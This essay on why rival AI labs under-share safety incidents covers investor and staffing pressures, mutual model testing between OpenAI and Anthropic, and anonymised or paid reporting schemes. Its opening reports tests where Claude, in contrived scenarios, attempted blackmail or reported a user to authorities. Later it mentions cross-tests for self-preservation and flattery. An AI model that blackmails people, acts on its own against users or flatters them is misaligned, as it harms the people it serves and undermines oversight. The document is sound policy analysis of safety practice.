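In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which Claude, placed in contrived situations, tried to blackmail someone or reported a user's wrongdoing to the authorities. Anthropic described the behaviour as concerning. Some news coverage treated it as a fault peculiar to Claude, but Anthropic later found that other developers' models would also resort to blackmail. A lab that looks for a common problem and reports it first can be blamed for it. A confidential report to five rivals would cause much less embarrassment than a public one, unless a rival used it against the lab.

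Investors may matter as much as customers. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were heading towards potentially record-breaking share offerings, though OpenAI had said it would not go public that year. An incident that becomes known just before an offering could lower the price of every share sold. A lab's rivalry cost could therefore be far higher than usual for a few months, and even a lab that normally reports everything would be tempted to delay reporting.

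But the same article reports that Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with that access would be much more likely than a rival to notice a withheld incident, and a lab has less to fear from showing an incident to evaluators who do not work for a competitor.

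### Staff and what they take with them

AI labs compete intensely for researchers, and TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety test rival models* mentions pay packages of $100 million for the most sought-after. A lab therefore has reason to worry about any incident report that rivals could use to recruit its staff. Safety researchers are the most likely to leave over an incident, and the lab needs them to prevent further incidents.

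Hiding an incident may drive away the same staff a lab fears losing if it reports the incident. If the whole safety team has already seen the logs, reporting the incident to rivals makes team members only slightly more likely to leave.

People who change jobs also take knowledge with them. California, where several frontier labs are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, but labs can still sue over trade secrets. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited xAI employees to obtain confidential information.

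Lawsuits of this kind can weaken the threat of expulsion by discouraging people from coming forward. A new recruit's account of an incident that the old employer never reported may be the best evidence the group will ever get. But the recruit could be accused of revealing a secret, and the new employer of soliciting it, so a cautious legal department will tell both to say nothing. To prevent this, members could agree in advance not to sue over good-faith disclosures to the group's central body about incidents covered by the arrangement.

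### Secrecy about safety research

Labs may also hold back safety research, which is less embarrassing than an incident but can be just as useful to a competitor. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the lab had become reluctant to publish work that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad compared with theirs.

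If a lab hesitates to publish an unflattering comparison, it will probably hesitate more to share an unflattering incident. This is not certain, because a lab may tell five rivals in confidence what it would not tell the public. Researchers at all three of the largest labs also still publish important safety work, and a paper can go unpublished because nobody had time to finish it.

Crash data from self-driving cars is a closer parallel to AI incident data. Sandhaus and colleagues studied in 2025 why the companies that make these cars rarely share such data, and concluded that they see what they learn from crashes as a competitive advantage. Reporting a crash hurts such a company's competitive position even if nobody blames it for the crash, because its rivals get a lesson they would otherwise have to learn for themselves. Promising confidentiality doesn't remove this harm, since passing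 on the lesson is the purpose of sharing.

### The talks on testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models in the summer of 2025 depended less on either lab's willingness to report than incident sharing does. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) describes the tests as an effort to understand problems that each lab's own tests may have missed. Dataconomy reports that the labs gave each other access to versions of their models with some safeguards reduced, and that the tests did not include GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released.

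Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves or helped people misuse them, among other things. Both companies published their results on the same day, and Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that the tests found flaws in both companies' models. Publishing together probably reduced the competitive disadvantage of disclosure, because neither company had to look worse than the other for being open.

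That same summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's broader access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said that access for safety evaluations would continue. The two companies were evidently able to keep a dispute about whether one was exploiting the other separate from their safety work, at least for a few months.

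In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic considered a more formal arrangement, which The Information first reported that September in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. According to a Chinese-language summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each would test the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, for vulnerabilities and possible dangers. Each also promised not to retain the other's data from the tests.

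Each of the two limits addresses something a lab has to fear from a rival. Excluding unreleased models protects the lab's lead, and the promise on data makes it harder for the tester to distill the lab's models using the data it collects. But the agreement, like the 2025 tests, would not have exposed an incident inside a lab's own test environment.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays that the two companies reached the contract stage but abandoned the deal unsigned "for unknown reasons". Ehsan argues that such a deal almost certainly cannot stay voluntary, because exposing its weaknesses hurts a lab commercially and immediately, while the safety benefit is spread widely. This account of the incentives is plausible, but it cannot be used to explain why these talks failed if nobody outside the companies knows the reason.

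Ehsan also raises a risk to the lab that receives a warning, which the payoff model leaves out. Elon Musk, who had proposed something similar, said that a lab's liability "would be enormous" if it released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. The same could apply to incident reports. If a lab reads how a rival's isolation failed, does nothing and then suffers the same failure, there is a written record that it knew of the risk. Lawyers may therefore see receiving reports as a danger too, which lowers b. For the public, this liability is a good reason to want labs to receive them.

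Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Musk had earlier suggested a much lighter arrangement, in which the leading companies would hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security problems. Labs might speak more freely on a call because it leaves less of a record than a written report. But the other labs would also have less evidence if one later turned out to have withheld something.

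### Arrangements designed for rivals

If rivalry keeps labs from reporting incidents, a sharing arrangement can try to reduce the competitive harm of reporting instead of raising the penalty for not reporting. Labs could send reports to a neutral body that removes the lab's name before passing them on. Aviation has worked like this for decades. American pilots can report safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate them and removes identifying details.

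In the payoff model, a lab with a rivalry cost of 15 loses that amount only if its rivals work out who sent the report. It will still report if they succeed up to about 73 per cent of the time, because the expected rivalry cost is then 11 or less. But anonymity is harder to protect among the six labs in the Forum's agreement than among thousands of pilots, because each lab can rule itself out and has only five possible senders to consider. A few details about the model's tools or the testing contractor could identify the sender, and those may be the details that make the report useful.

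The neutral body would have to keep its own record of which lab sent each report. Otherwise nobody could tell which labs were contributing, and free-riders would be even safer from expulsion. The body could also pass questions back to the sender, letting a lab explain a failure to its rivals without identifying itself.

Another approach is to control when rivals receive shared information. *How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration Among Competing Parties* (Azar, Goldwasser and Park, 2016) describes schemes in which competitors pool data and then receive results in turn, each result better than the last. A participant's reward depends on how much its result improves on what was already public and on how early it can publish. Where possible, the scheme chooses an order that leaves everyone at least as well off as they would have been working alone.

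Labs could adopt a rule based partly on one from genetics. At a meeting in Fort Lauderdale in 2003, leading researchers agreed to release their data as soon as they had it, while others held off publishing until the team that produced the data had published a first analysis. Under the labs' version, members would receive the technical warning immediately but could not mention the incident to anyone outside the group for three months, which would give the lab responsible time to fix the problem and tell its own customers. Delaying the warning itself would be a mistake, since an escaped model or a dangerous jailbreak can do its damage in days.

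Azar and colleagues assume that participants enter true data. They think this is reasonable in science, where others can try to replicate a result and a failed replication would hurt the team's reputation, but they acknowledge that businesses may have reason to lie. Rival labs cannot replicate a near miss they have never heard of, so a delay protects labs that report without exposing those that don't.

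Limits on use, such as the Forum's list of permitted purposes, work better against exploitation that outsiders can see. If a salesperson at one lab tells a bank about another lab's confidential incident, the bank may well tell the other lab, which then has a witness to the breach. An engineer who uses a rival's report to improve a product may leave no evidence that the rival can see. Members could keep the reports within a small safety team that has no part in sales or recruitment, though the team would still have to tell engineers what to fix.

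A group can also pay for reports. In the six-lab example, one lab's reports are worth 100 per period to the other five together. If reporting costs the lab 35, the others could cover its rivalry cost of 15 by paying 3 each and still gain. When all six report, every lab pays 15 and receives 15, so the payments cancel out. A lab that withholds still pays for the others' reports but receives no payment itself. This lowers the value of withholding over time from 690 to 586, while reporting is worth 650.

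Paying for reports means the group does not have to detect missing ones, but somebody must judge what each report is worth. A flat fee would bring in many trivial reports and would fall far short of what a lab would lose by admitting a serious failure. The neutral body could set the price after reading the report, but a lab deciding whether to report a failure would want to know the price beforehand.

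*Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies payments that depend on how a participant's data compares with everyone else's. The participants are competitors, and each wants an accurate estimate for itself and inaccurate ones for the others. In the simplest case, each sends the average of its own data to a server, which returns the overall average. A participant can add noise to what it sends and then correct the result for that noise, just as the first lab added back its 7. Adding noise can have the same effect as hiding part of the data. Dorner and colleagues find that rational competitors often distort their data so heavily that the collaboration becomes useless.

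Their remedy is to charge participants whose data looks manipulated and pay the money to the others. If everyone is honest, the payments are expected to cancel out, so they don't deter honest participants from joining. For estimating averages, they also found a method that doesn't use money, in which the server sends noisier results to participants whose data looks manipulated. In experiments with handwriting and Twitter data, the incentives made honesty the better strategy.

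Such payments suit data on which honest participants should roughly agree, but honest labs' incident counts can differ widely. Suppose each lab pays the square of the gap between its own count and the average of the other three. If the first lab truthfully reported its 7 incidents, it would be 4 away from the others' average of 3 and would pay 16. If it reported 0, it would be only 3 away and would pay 9, so the rule would reward it for lying. The payments would work much better if the labs all ran the same jailbreak test on the same model and reported how often the jailbreak succeeded, because a lab that made up its result would then stand out.
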